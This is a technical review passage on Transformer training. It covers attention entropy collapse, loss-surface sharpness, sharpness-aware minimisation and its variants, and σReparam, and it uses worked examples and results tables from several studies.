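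Large logits also make attention switch abruptly between tokens. Suppose the gap between two tokens' logits is s·w, where w is a weight and s a scale. At w = 0 the tokens share attention equally, and the slope of the first token's share with respect to w is s/4, which is 0.25 for a scale of 1 and 2.5 for a scale of 10. At w = 0.5 the slope is 0.24 at the smaller scale and 0.07 at the larger one. The larger scale therefore makes the function steeper near the tie but flatter in most other places. With a squared-error loss, the curvature at the tie grows with the square of the slope, from 0.0625 to 6.25 if the two value vectors differ by one unit. A few near-ties among the many rows in a training set could produce a large λ_max even if most rows have saturated.

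Gradients can also bypass the softmax derivative. In Emadi's analysis, a change in a layer's input affects its output through both the attention weights and the value vectors. Saturation blocks only the first path. If all seven tokens of an input attend only to token 3, the gradients of all seven outputs add up at that token's value vector. If attention is uniform, each value vector receives a seventh of every output's gradient.

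Hong and Lee bound the gradient using the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, which can be the same for two different kinds of collapse. With seven tokens, it is √7, about 2.6, both when every token attends only to token 3 and when every token attends only to itself. The spectral norm is √7 in the first case but 1 in the second. So low entropy raises the gradients passing through the value vectors mainly when many tokens attend to the same few tokens.

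Qi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, found a matching difference in real training. They call a collapse benign if the attention matrix is nearly the identity, with each token attending to itself, and malignant if the matrix also has low rank. Benign collapse turned the attention layer into a linear one in a network that trained normally. Malignant collapse usually came with a crash. In a vision Transformer trained without warmup, the spectral norm of the product of the query and key weights rose slowly and then jumped to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. In a successful run with a long warmup, it settled at a moderate value.

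A norm of that size multiplies any gradient that still passes through the softmax, which can be most of the gradient when a row's top scores are nearly tied. The low rank in the crashed runs conflicts with the high rank that Zhai and colleagues saw, so collapse may have more than one form. Qi and colleagues tracked norms and gradients but not Hessian eigenvalues, so their results are more relevant to instability than to sharpness. They do show that near-zero entropy is not enough to make training fail.

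### Networks without attention can be sharper

Zhai and colleagues cite the Hessian measurements of Chen and colleagues as evidence that high curvature causes instability. Those measurements fit less well with the idea that the curvature comes from attention. Besides the ResNet and the vision Transformer (ViT), Chen and colleagues measured Mixer-B/16, which has no attention and mixes information between image patches with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). They also trained a ViT without the softmax, using the products of queries and keys directly as weights.

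| | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 without softmax | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ_max | 179.8 | 738.8 | 1236.2 | 1644.4 |
| Training loss | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Training loss after adding noise to the weights | 2.39 | 6.66 | 7.01 | 7.78 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.5% | 74.6% | 70.5% | 66.4% |

The Mixer cannot undergo attention entropy collapse, yet its λ_max is more than twice the ViT's. Removing the softmax, the operation that makes collapse possible, raised λ_max by two-thirds and cut accuracy by 4.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues argue that without the softmax restricting the attention weights, the network can fit the training images more closely but generalises worse.

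The softmax test shows that a Transformer can be very sharp for reasons other than entropy collapse. It does not rule out collapse as a cause of sharpness in the ordinary ViT, since Chen and colleagues do not report that model's attention entropy. Across the four networks, lower training loss went with higher λ_max, so how closely a network fits its training data may matter more than whether it has attention. But λ_max also depends on the optimiser and learning rate, so four networks are not enough to settle this.

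Chen and colleagues then looked for the source of the curvature inside each network. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the part of the Hessian for one group of weights, ignoring interactions with the other weights.

| Group of weights | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, which turns image patches into vectors | 300.4 | 1042.3 |
| Layers that mix patches (attention in the ViT, MLPs in the Mixer) | 179.8 | 95.8 |
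| MLPs that process each patch separately | 281.4 | 417.9 |
| Block 1 | 44.4 | 239.3 |
| Block 6 | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| Block 12 | 26.9 | 5.1 |
| Whole network | 738.8 | 1644.4 |

In the ViT, attention had the lowest curvature of the three layer types, and the embedding had the highest. In both networks, earlier blocks had higher curvature.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the Hessian of an MLP. Layer k multiplies its input a_{k−1} by a weight matrix W_k to get h_k, then applies an activation function f. The part of the Hessian that belongs to W_k is

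H_k = (a_{k−1} a_{k−1}ᵀ) ⊗ 𝓗_k, with 𝓗_k = B_k W_{k+1}ᵀ 𝓗_{k+1} W_{k+1} B_k + D_k.

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. 𝓗_k is the curvature of the loss with respect to h_k. B_k contains the slopes of the activation function, and D_k contains its second derivatives multiplied by the gradient of the loss. The largest eigenvalue of H_k is the squared length of the layer's input times the largest eigenvalue of 𝓗_k.

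The formula works backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies the curvature by the square of its weights and slopes. In a network with one unit per layer, slopes of 1 and no D term, weights of 1.2 multiply the curvature by 1.44 per layer, or about 38 over ten layers, while weights of 0.8 reduce it to about 1%. Curvature therefore builds up in early layers when later layers amplify their inputs, and large enough weights can cause this even in a network without attention.

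The formula covers plain MLPs and leaves out attention and skip connections, so it fits the Mixer better than the ViT. The largest eigenvalue is 47 times as high in the Mixer's first block as in its last, but only 1.7 times as high in the ViT. Attention could still contribute to the ViT's sharpness even though its own weights have low curvature. A layer that amplifies its input raises the curvature of every layer before it, including the embedding, and a collapsed attention layer can amplify its input.

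### Other sources of curvature

Entropy collapse can make a Transformer sharp, but it is probably not the main cause of sharpness. The temperature experiment gives good evidence that a sudden increase in logit scale can push λ_max past the stability threshold. Nobody has shown that the gradual fall in entropy during an ordinary run does the same, and high curvature is common in networks that cannot undergo entropy collapse. SAM also improved accuracy more for the attention-free Mixer than for the ViT.

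Ordinary training itself makes the loss sharper. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG convolutional network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with step sizes so small that the threshold never limited λ_max, which rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. They do not know why this progressive sharpening happens, but they found less of it in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. The training data also affect sharpness. When Chen and colleagues trained the same ViT-B/16 on heavily altered copies of the images, its λ_max was 1659.3, more than twice the value from ordinary training.

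Depth is another cause of sharpness. *Taming Curvature* (2026) rescales the Hessian for the optimiser and estimates its largest eigenvalue while a large Transformer trains. It then adds layers gradually, keeping curvature within a limit, and each new layer initially leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This reduced loss spikes and widened the range of learning rates at which training was stable.

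Instability can also occur while attention is still spread out. Emadi compared two placements of layer normalisation in the 774-million-parameter models. Training averaged 35 gradient spikes per run with normalisation after each layer's skip connection, against 9 with normalisation before each layer. Most of the extra spikes came in the first 150 or so updates. In two of the three runs with normalisation after the skip connection, attention stayed close to uniform throughout and the loss stopped improving.

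Recent work on language models suggests that high curvature is normal even in successful training. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that training with AdamW reaches the edge of stability across model sizes. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reduces the computation needed for such measurements. It finds the smallest learning rate η_c at which the next update would raise the loss, which takes five or six evaluations of the network, and defines critical sharpness as 2/η_c. For a quadratic loss with one weight, critical sharpness equals the curvature a. In a large network it equals λ_max only if the gradient points along the sharpest direction, but it still reproduces both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability.

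The right measure of sharpness also depends on the optimiser. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that updates whole weight matrices. The paper's measure of sharpness limits the spectral norm of the change to each matrix and divides the resulting curvature by the size of the gradient. Detecting attention collapse requires measuring the entropy itself, because a high λ_max at the end of training is weak evidence of collapse if a healthy network's curvature rises until the optimiser's step size stops it.

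## How does sharpness-aware minimisation work?

An ordinary optimiser lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights instead. Foret and colleagues write this goal as a minimum over the weights w of a maximum over nudges ε:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

The length of the nudge, ‖ε‖, can be at most the perturbation radius ρ. The inner maximum equals the training loss L(w) plus the worst-case sharpness, which is the largest increase in loss within that radius. The objective therefore favours weights with a slightly higher training loss if their neighbourhood is flatter. Foret and colleagues add a weight-decay term and motivate the objective with an upper bound on the expected risk.

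### From the objective to an algorithm

Finding the true maximum would take a separate optimisation at every training step. Foret and colleagues approximate the loss near w by a straight line, L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·g, where g is the gradient at w. Among all nudges of length ρ, the product ε·g is largest when ε points the same way as g. The approximate worst nudge is therefore

ε̂ = ρ g/‖g‖,

and the line predicts a rise in loss of ρ‖g‖.

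The optimiser then needs the gradient of L(w + ε̂) with respect to w. Since ε̂ itself depends on w, the chain rule gives two terms. One is the ordinary gradient at w + ε̂. The other contains the derivative of ε̂, which involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop this second term to save computation. In an initial experiment, keeping it made the results worse, and they did not explain why.

One SAM update has four steps:

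1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w on a batch of examples.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρ g/‖g‖.
3. Compute a second gradient g′ at this uphill point, on the same batch.
4. Go back to w and update it with the second gradient: w ← w − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

Momentum SGD, Adam or another base optimiser can use g′ wherever it would have used g.

The second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Du, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Improved Training of Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. SGD processed 557 images per second and reached 81.89% accuracy, while SAM processed 276 and reached 84.46%. To account for the extra computation, Foret and colleagues trained their models without SAM for both the standard number of epochs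 and twice that number, and reported the better result. SAM still reduced the CIFAR-100 error of a Wide ResNet, another convolutional network, from 18.8% to 16.5%.

### SAM as a penalty on the gradient

If the loss at the uphill point is about L(w) + ρ‖g‖, lowering it means lowering the loss and the length of the gradient together. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, started from that penalty, with an adjustable strength c. The gradient of L + c‖g‖ is

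g + c H g/‖g‖,

where H is the Hessian. H is far too large to compute for a real network, but the formula only needs its product with one vector. The change in the gradient over a short uphill move gives that product: H g/‖g‖ ≈ (g′ − g)/ρ. Substituting it produces a mixture of the two gradients,

(1 − α) g + α g′, with α = c/ρ.

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training and setting it to 1 gives SAM, so SAM is a gradient penalty whose strength always equals its radius. Zhao and colleagues tuned α separately and got a CIFAR-100 error of 16.02% with a Wide ResNet, compared with 16.53% for SAM and 18.99% for ordinary training.

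The gradient is zero at every minimum, sharp or flat, so this penalty cannot by itself favour one minimum over another. The preference comes from the next term in the expansion. Wen and colleagues write the rise in loss at the uphill point as

ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² × (the curvature in the direction of g),

plus smaller terms. Close to a minimum the first part vanishes and the curvature remains.

### A worked example

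Consider a network with one input, one hidden unit, no activation function and two weights, x and y. Its output is xy times the input. If the only training example has input 1 and right answer 1, half the squared error is

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)².

The gradient is (xy − 1) × (y, x), and the loss is zero everywhere on the curve xy = 1. On that curve, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and λ_max = x² + y². λ_max is 16.06 at (4, 0.25), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1), the flattest minimum with positive weights.

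Suppose the weights are at (4, 0.3), a little off the curve, and ρ is 0.1.

1. The product xy is 1.2, so the loss is 0.020 and the gradient is 0.2 × (0.3, 4) = (0.06, 0.8), with length 0.802.
2. A move of length 0.1 in that direction leads to about (4.007, 0.400), where the loss is 0.181.
3. The product there is 1.602, so the second gradient is 0.602 × (0.400, 4.007), or about (0.24, 2.41).
4. With a learning rate of 0.01, SAM moves the weights from (4, 0.3) to (3.9976, 0.2759). Plain gradient descent would move them to (3.9994, 0.2920).

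The loss rose by 0.161 in the ascent step. The gradient term accounts for 0.080 of this and the curvature term for 0.081, so at this radius the two contribute about equally.

The two methods end at different points on the curve. Let D = x² − y², which is 15.91 at the start. A plain gradient step multiplies D by exactly 1 − η²(xy − 1)². With η = 0.01, the first step lowers D by 0.00006, and later steps lower it less as xy approaches 1. With infinitely small steps, D would not change. Plain gradient descent therefore stops near (4.00, 0.25), where λ_max is 16.04.

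SAM's second gradient comes from a point where y is larger relative to x, so it reduces x slightly more. The first SAM step lowers D by 0.0054, about 80 times as much as the plain step. SAM keeps lowering D on the curve, where each step multiplies it by about 1 − 2ηρ². Since λ_max = √(D² + 4) there, λ_max falls towards 2. The table gives the path this approximation predicts for η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1.

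| SAM steps | D | Weights (x, y) | λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | (4.00, 0.25) | 16.0 |
| 5,000 | 5.9 | (2.45, 0.41) | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | (1.60, 0.63) | 2.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | (1.08, 0.93) | 2.0 |

The product is the same at every point on the curve, so the network computes the same function throughout. SAM has cut λ_max to an eighth of its initial value without changing the test loss. Adaptive sharpness, by contrast, is constant along the curve, with a largest eigenvalue of 2.

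In a larger network, moving along the minima can change what the network computes. Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, started a ResNet-18 image classifier from a deliberately bad minimum, with 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 48% on the test images. Gradient descent stayed there, while SAM raised the test accuracy and kept the training accuracy at 100%. Moving along the minima helped here, but the experiment does not show that lower curvature was the reason.

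### Which measure of sharpness does SAM reduce?

The example has only one curved direction, so λ_max and the trace of the Hessian are equal on the curve. In general they differ, and SAM's two approximations make it unclear which of them the algorithm lowers.

Wen and colleagues proved that SAM with full-batch gradients lowers λ_max. SAM first follows ordinary gradient descent to within a distance of order ηρ of the minima. It then drifts along them in the direction that reduces λ_max fastest, over a number of steps of order 1/(ηρ²). They assume that the minima form a smooth surface, that one eigenvalue is strictly the largest, and that ρ is small compared with η. In the worked example, ρ is ten times η, which violates the last assumption, but the drift rate still matches the theorem exactly.

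Wen and colleagues also showed that an optimiser that exactly minimised the loss at the uphill point would reduce the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, because that loss is lowest when the gradient points in the least curved direction. SAM instead applies g′ at w, a shortcut that pushes the gradient towards the most curved direction.

A quadratic bowl shows why. Each SAM step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by

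1 − ηλ − ηρλ²/‖g‖.

As the weights approach the minimum, ‖g‖ shrinks and the last term grows, fastest in the sharpest direction. Eventually the factor in that direction reaches −1, and the weights jump back and forth across the valley without getting closer to the minimum. In all other directions the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the displacements shrink to zero. The remaining gradient points along the sharpest direction, so the uphill move measures λ_max.

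With a batch size of 1, SAM lowers the trace instead. If the network has a single output, the loss on one example has only one curved direction at a minimum with zero loss, so the uphill move measures that example's whole curvature. Averaging over examples gives the trace of the full Hessian. Ordinary batches lie between one example and the full dataset, and Wen and colleagues note that the gradient need not align with the sharpest direction for them. Foret and colleagues found that SAM has a stronger effect on test results when each processor computes a separate uphill move on its share of the batch, which also suggests that the number of examples behind each move matters.

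Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give a formula that covers batches of any size b. They call a minimum linearly stable if SAM, started close enough to it, keeps the expected loss within a constant multiple of its starting value. Every such minimum satisfies

λ_max ≤ ∛( bΓ / (2ρη²) ),

where Γ is an upper limit on the average gradient length during training. For example, a batch size of 128, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 and Γ = 1 give a limit of 40. Doubling ρ lowers the limit by 21%, and doubling η lowers it by 37%. The proof applies to the squared-error loss near a minimum with zero training loss, and it treats the network as linear in its weights there.

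To test the formula, Deng and Pang trained 900 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, with two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. λ_max tended to fall as the radius grew in all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, and the trend was statistically significant in 49. In a separate comparison on ResNet-18, λ_max was 290.5 after SGD and 166.6 after SAM. This is good evidence that SAM lowers λ_max in convolutional networks.

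Deng and Pang's accuracy results fit less well with the idea that flatter is better. When they pooled all the settings, test accuracy was higher where the formula's limit on λ_max was looser, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 for both architectures. A tighter limit on λ_max is therefore a poor guide to which settings generalise best. The comparison does not show that flatness is harmful, because batch size, learning rate and radius all varied and some of the radii were large enough to hurt accuracy.

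### Does SAM converge?

With a fixed radius ρ, SAM generally does not settle at a minimum. In *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Adly and Le (2026) studied SAM on smooth functions without the noise of random batches. If the curvature never exceeds M, their theorem guarantees that the gradient length falls to about Mρ but no further.

A one-weight quadratic bowl with curvature 1 reaches that floor exactly. Suppose ρ = 0.1, the step size is 1 and the weight starts at 0.1. SAM moves uphill to 0.2, finds a gradient of 0.2 there and steps from 0.1 to −0.1. The next step returns the weight to 0.1, and the cycle repeats forever. Smaller steps bring the weight closer to the minimum. Wen and colleagues showed that, for quadratic bowls with step size η and largest curvature λ_max, the final distance from the minimum is ηρλ_max/(2 − ηλ_max), which is less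 than a tenth of ρ when ηλ_max is 0.16.

Adly and Le remove the floor on the gradient length by clipping the uphill move. Far from a minimum, the move keeps its usual length, and near one it shrinks in proportion to the gradient. They prove that the gradient then goes to zero. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long curved valley, ordinary SAM's gradient length was still 0.0033 after 800,001 gradient evaluations. A clipped variant reached 0.00000001 after 174,433 evaluations, and plain gradient descent did so after 87,228. Ordinary SAM's loss was already below one hundred-millionth, so the floor made little difference to the fit.

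Removing the floor probably also removes the drift towards flatter minima. Near a minimum, the clipped rule becomes unnormalised SAM, which moves uphill by ρg instead of ρg/‖g‖. Dai and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of losses, unnormalised SAM with a small radius and learning rate travels only a limited distance once the loss is close to its minimum. In the worked example, the change in D per step becomes proportional to (xy − 1)² and shrinks to zero as the weights approach the curve. Standard SAM keeps moving along the minima and doesn't come to rest because its uphill move has the same length however small the gradient is.

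Dividing by the gradient's length also makes training more stable. For bowl-shaped losses, Dai and colleagues proved that SAM stays near the minimum at any learning rate at which gradient descent converges. Unnormalised SAM, which omits this division, can diverge at lower learning rates. With a curvature of 16 and ρ = 0.1, its learning rate limit is 0.048, compared with 0.125 for gradient descent and SAM.

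### Choosing the radius

In the worked example, the drift speed grows with ρ², so doubling the radius makes SAM reach the flat region four times as fast. But a larger radius also increases the bouncing and makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. At (4, 0.3), the approximation underestimates the rise in loss by about a tenth when ρ is 0.01 and by half when ρ is 0.1.

Foret and colleagues chose ρ by testing six values from 0.01 to 0.5 on a held-out tenth of the training data, and found that 0.05 was a solid default. The best value depends on the network and on how the uphill move is defined, so values of ρ from different variants of SAM are not comparable.

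Deng and Pang propose TLC-SAM, which adjusts the radius ρ during training. It compares the rise in loss predicted by a linear approximation with the actual rise, increasing ρ when the relative error is falling and reducing it when the error is growing. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ρ began at 0.1 and often reached 0.3 late in training. Accuracy was 81.61%, against 81.08% with a fixed radius, and λ_max fell from 166.6 to 150.8. Across six combinations of network and dataset, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.01 to +0.53 percentage points.

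### A more faithful implementation

SAM takes a gradient from one point and applies it at another, and it is not obvious why that should help. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that SAM's gradient g′ points more accurately than the plain gradient g towards the highest nearby loss. This is true in the worked example at (4, 0.3), where g points 4.3° away from the y-axis, while g′ and the direction of the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 are both 5.7° away.

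The match is much rougher in real networks. Chen and Zhou plotted the loss around a ResNet-18 during training and found that g′ often pointed well away from the highest loss, by an amount that varied over the run. Taking four shorter uphill steps instead of one did not improve SAM's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 80.65% with four steps and 80.93% with one, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The path curves over several steps, so the gradient at its end may be a poor guide to directions from the starting point.

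XSAM searches explicitly for the direction in which the loss is highest. It measures the loss at a fixed distance from the weights w, in 20 to 40 directions within the plane that contains the uphill move and the gradient at its end. The weights then move away from the direction with the highest loss. The angle of this direction changes slowly, so XSAM repeats the search only once per epoch. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours, compared with 2.40 hours for SAM.

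| Task | SAM | XSAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 80.93% | 81.24% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (accuracy) | 77.04% | 77.22% |
| Small vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 67.80% | 68.32% |
| Transformer, translation (BLEU score, higher is better) | 35.30 | 35.63 |

XSAM still needs two gradients per update, and its gains are consistent but small. Finding the worst nearby point more accurately therefore adds a little to SAM's benefit, at least on these tasks.

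### Cheaper variants

Du and colleagues' method, ESAM, reduces the computation needed for both gradients. It perturbs only a random subset of the weights and computes the second gradient only on the examples whose loss rose most during the uphill move. This lowers the extra computation from 100% to about 40% of that used in ordinary training, with accuracy equal to or better than SAM's in their tests on convolutional networks. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (Lee, 2025) penalises the gradient of only a few critical layers, which is enough to keep the gradient of the whole network small.

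Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026) remove the extra gradient in *EMASAM*. Their method keeps a running average of the weights over recent steps. It moves a distance ρ from that average towards the current weights, computes one gradient there and uses it to update the current weights. The averaged weights are the final model. They compared the method with others on a ViT-B/16 vision Transformer trained on ImageNet.

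| Method | Gradients per update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 69.16% |
| SAM on a random half of the updates | 1.5 on average | 69.58% |
| Weight averaging alone | 1 | 71.04% |
| SAM | 2 | 71.19% |
| EMASAM | 1 | 72.00% |

Weight averaging alone accounts for about two-thirds of EMASAM's gain over AdamW and almost matches SAM with half the computation. Replacing the nudge with a random one of the same length cut accuracy to 46.67%, so the direction of the nudge also matters. Ratchatorn and Tanaka measured accuracy and computation but not sharpness, so their results do not show whether EMASAM finds flatter minima than weight averaging does.

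## Does SAM work by restoring attention entropy?

SAM treats attention weights like any others, but it could still help Transformers by keeping attention from collapsing. If so, attention entropy should be higher after training with SAM, and another method that raises entropy should bring a similar gain on new data. One such method is σReparam, which Zhai and colleagues designed to prevent collapse by controlling the size of the weights, without changing the loss function.

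### How σReparam works

Zhai and colleagues replace each weight matrix W in the network with

Ŵ = γ W / σ(W),

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a single trained number that starts at 1. Dividing by σ(W) sets the largest stretching factor to 1, so γ alone determines the spectral norm of the matrix that the network uses. Adam changes γ by about one learning rate per step, however wide the matrix is. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is a change of about 0.001. An ordinary Adam update to a matrix of width 768 has a spectral norm of at least about 0.02 if the gradient's noise is as large as its mean.

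The extra computation is small. Power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, estimates σ(W) with two matrix–vector products per step. After training, the network can store Ŵ and run at its usual speed.

Because γ can take any value, σReparam doesn't restrict what the network can compute. An older method, spectral normalisation, divides by σ(W) but has no γ, so it fixes every spectral norm at 1. It trained stably on ImageNet but reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for σReparam with the same simplified recipe. In Zhai and colleagues' image classifiers, σReparam kept the spectral norms of the attention weights lower, and attention entropy stayed higher and declined smoothly.

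### Stability without better generalisation

Zhai and colleagues took a well-tuned recipe for training ViT-B on ImageNet and tried two values each for the learning rate, batch size and warmup length. All eight combinations except the original diverged. When they applied σReparam to every linear layer and removed layer normalisation, all eight converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%.

The improvement over a well-tuned baseline was much smaller. DeiT-B, the same network trained with a standard published recipe, scored 81.8%, and the σReparam version scored 82.2%. Compared with a second strong recipe, σReparam was slightly worse for ViT-B (81.9% against 82.1%) but better for the larger ViT-L (82.4% against 81.5%) and ViT-H (81.1% against 80.9%). σReparam therefore mostly widened the range of settings in which training succeeds.

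The English–German translation results showed more clearly that stability and generalisation do not always go together. DeepNorm stabilises deep Transformers by rescaling their skip connections and starting weights. Zhai and colleagues trained DeepNorm Transformers with and without σReparam, three times at each depth. A higher BLEU score means that a translation matches a human one more closely.

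| Encoder and decoder layers | DeepNorm: runs that diverged | DeepNorm: test BLEU | With σReparam: runs that diverged | With σReparam: test BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 0 of 3 | 27.9 | 0 of 3 | 27.7 |
| 18 + 18 | 0 of 3 | 29.2 | 0 of 3 | 28.6 |
| 50 + 50 | 0 of 3 | 29.2 | 0 of 3 | 28.3 |
| 100 + 100 | 2 of 3 | 29.2 | 0 of 3 | 28.0 |

With DeepNorm at 100 + 100 layers, σReparam kept attention entropy from collapsing and every run finished. But the one DeepNorm run that finished without σReparam translated better, and the gap in BLEU grew with depth. Without DeepNorm, σReparam stabilised networks of 50 + 50 layers, all of which had diverged without it, but none of 100 + 100.

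Self-supervised image training gave a similar result. Zhai and colleagues trained each version ten times with SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, and σReparam was the most stable. In longer training, σReparam's best accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 74.4% for a competing method that froze the layer that turns image patches into vectors. Freezing that layer did not protect against entropy collapse. Combining σReparam with layer normalisation reached 74.5%.

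Qi and colleagues control weight growth through the optimiser instead. Their version of AdamW limits the spectral norm of each update to a fraction τ, around 0.005, of the weights' spectral norm. If a weight matrix has norm 2 and its update, before multiplying by the learning rate, has norm 1, the learning rate cannot exceed 0.01. This let them train Transformers without warmup, where ordinary AdamW crashed. Compared with AdamW with warmup, accuracy on ImageNet changed by between −0.04 and +0.36 percentage points across four vision models, and the loss of a small GPT language model fell from 2.848 to 2.840. Preventing a crash lets a network reach its usual performance, but that is different from making it generalise better than a network that trained normally.

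### A forecasting problem with a known answer

Ilbert and colleagues compared σReparam with SAM on an artificial problem where the best possible forecast is known. The input X is a table of 7 channels by 512 past time steps, and the target Y is the next 96 steps of each channel. They filled X with random normal numbers and computed

Y = X W_toy + ε,

where W_toy is a fixed random matrix and ε is noise. They generated 10,000 pairs for training and 5,000 for validation.

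Each channel's future depends only on its own past, through the same weights for all channels. The ideal forecaster is therefore linear, and ordinary least squares finds it almost exactly because there are 70,000 training rows to estimate 512 coefficients for each output. Ilbert and colleagues call the least-squares solution the oracle. If all the random numbers have variance 1, forecasting zero every time gives a squared error of about 513, while the oracle's error is about 1, the variance of the noise.

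Their Transformer has one layer and one attention head:

f(X) = [X + A(X) X W_V W_O] W.

1. The attention layer computes A(X), a 7 × 7 matrix, by comparing the channels' queries and keys.
2. It averages the channels with these weights and passes the result through W_V and W_O, which together map 512 time steps to 512.
3. A skip connection adds the original input.
4. The matrix W turns the 512 resulting numbers per channel into 96 forecasts.

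This design is called channel-wise attention because each token holds one variable's whole history. Many forecasting Transformers instead use temporal attention, in which each token is a time step. With 512 time steps, a temporal attention matrix has 262,144 entries, while the channel-wise matrix here has 49. Channel-wise attention also needs no positional encoding, the extra signal that marks token order, because the order of the variables carries no information. On real forecasting data, Ilbert and colleagues found that the channel-wise version of their plain Transformer had 13% lower squared error than the temporal one.

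The Transformer can represent the ideal forecaster exactly. If W_V W_O is zero and W equals W_toy, the attention layer adds nothing and the output is X W_toy. If each channel attends only to itself, A is the identity matrix and the model becomes the linear function X(I + W_V W_O)W, which matches the ideal forecaster whenever (I + W_V W_O)W equals W_toy. Proposition 2.1 of Ilbert and colleagues is a related result, but it guarantees a suitable W for only one input at a time, whereas these two solutions work for every input.

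### SAM succeeded without raising entropy

Ilbert and colleagues first trained the model with Adam. After one epoch, its attention matrix was close to the identity and barely changed afterwards. The model's validation loss was well above the oracle's.

Ilbert and colleagues froze the attention weights W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O at their random starting values and trained only W. This improved the validation loss, so training the attention had made the model worse. They tried two remedies on the full model, σReparam and SAM. Their poster marks the attention-entropy scale at 0.01, 0.06 and 1.94, which is almost the maximum for seven channels.

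| Model | Attention entropy | λ_max | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Adam | Falls close to zero | Highest | Well above the optimum |
| Frozen random attention | Stays near the maximum | Orders of magnitude lower | Better, but above the optimum |
| σReparam | High | Not reported | About the same as frozen attention |
| SAM | Close to zero, rising slightly late in training | About 10,000 times lower than with Adam | Close to the optimum |

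SAM nearly reached the least-squares optimum while attention entropy stayed low. σReparam raised entropy but did not reach the optimum. Ilbert and colleagues conclude that entropy collapse is benign in this setting.

The result contradicts both predictions of the entropy account. SAM's gain came with almost no change in entropy, and the large rise in entropy under σReparam brought only a small gain. SAM also cut λ_max sharply, which fits the idea that flatness matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The model with frozen attention also had low λ_max and did not reach the optimum. Its λ_max may not be comparable, though, because a Hessian over only the trained weights would leave out attention.

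The frozen model's almost uniform attention is an obstacle unrelated to the loss surface. Each channel's forecast receives about a seventh of every other channel's history, passed through W_V W_O. The other channels contain no information about the target and act as noise. No single W can remove this interference for all inputs without also removing part of the signal. This also suggests why high entropy is a poor goal on this problem. Attention is most useful here when it keeps the channels separate, and the identity matrix does that with zero entropy.

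It is unclear what was wrong with the Adam-trained model, because its attention was also nearly the identity. Ilbert and colleagues rule out the choice of optimiser, because plain SGD, and AdamW with a weight decay of 0.001, failed to converge, while AdamW with a weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.00001 behaved like Adam. They also rule out excess capacity, because training the attention adds only about 2% more parameters. That figure is hard to reconcile with the layer sizes they report. A model dimension of 16 gives the four attention matrices 4 × 512 × 16 = 32,768 weights, compared with 49,152 in W, so overfitting remains possible.

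Entropy may also be too coarse to detect the problem, because it measures how concentrated an attention row is but not which channel the row favours. A row that puts all its weight on the wrong channel has zero entropy, as does a row that puts it all on the right one. SAM might reduce such errors on a few inputs, or it might keep W_V W_O W small enough that the errors do little harm. Either change could lower the validation loss without raising attention entropy, but Ilbert and colleagues did not test this.

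### Why might σReparam fail here?

Ilbert and colleagues suggest that σReparam lowers the rank of the attention matrix. If the rank is 1, every channel attends to the others in the same way and receives the same average. Their Proposition 2.2 uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, as a smooth substitute for rank. With ‖·‖_* for the nuclear norm, ‖·‖₂ for the spectral norm and ‖X‖_F² for the sum of the squared entries of X, it states

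‖X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ‖_* ≤ ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖₂ ‖X‖_F².

The matrix on the left contains the attention logits up to a constant factor, so shrinking the query and key weights shrinks the nuclear norm of the logits.

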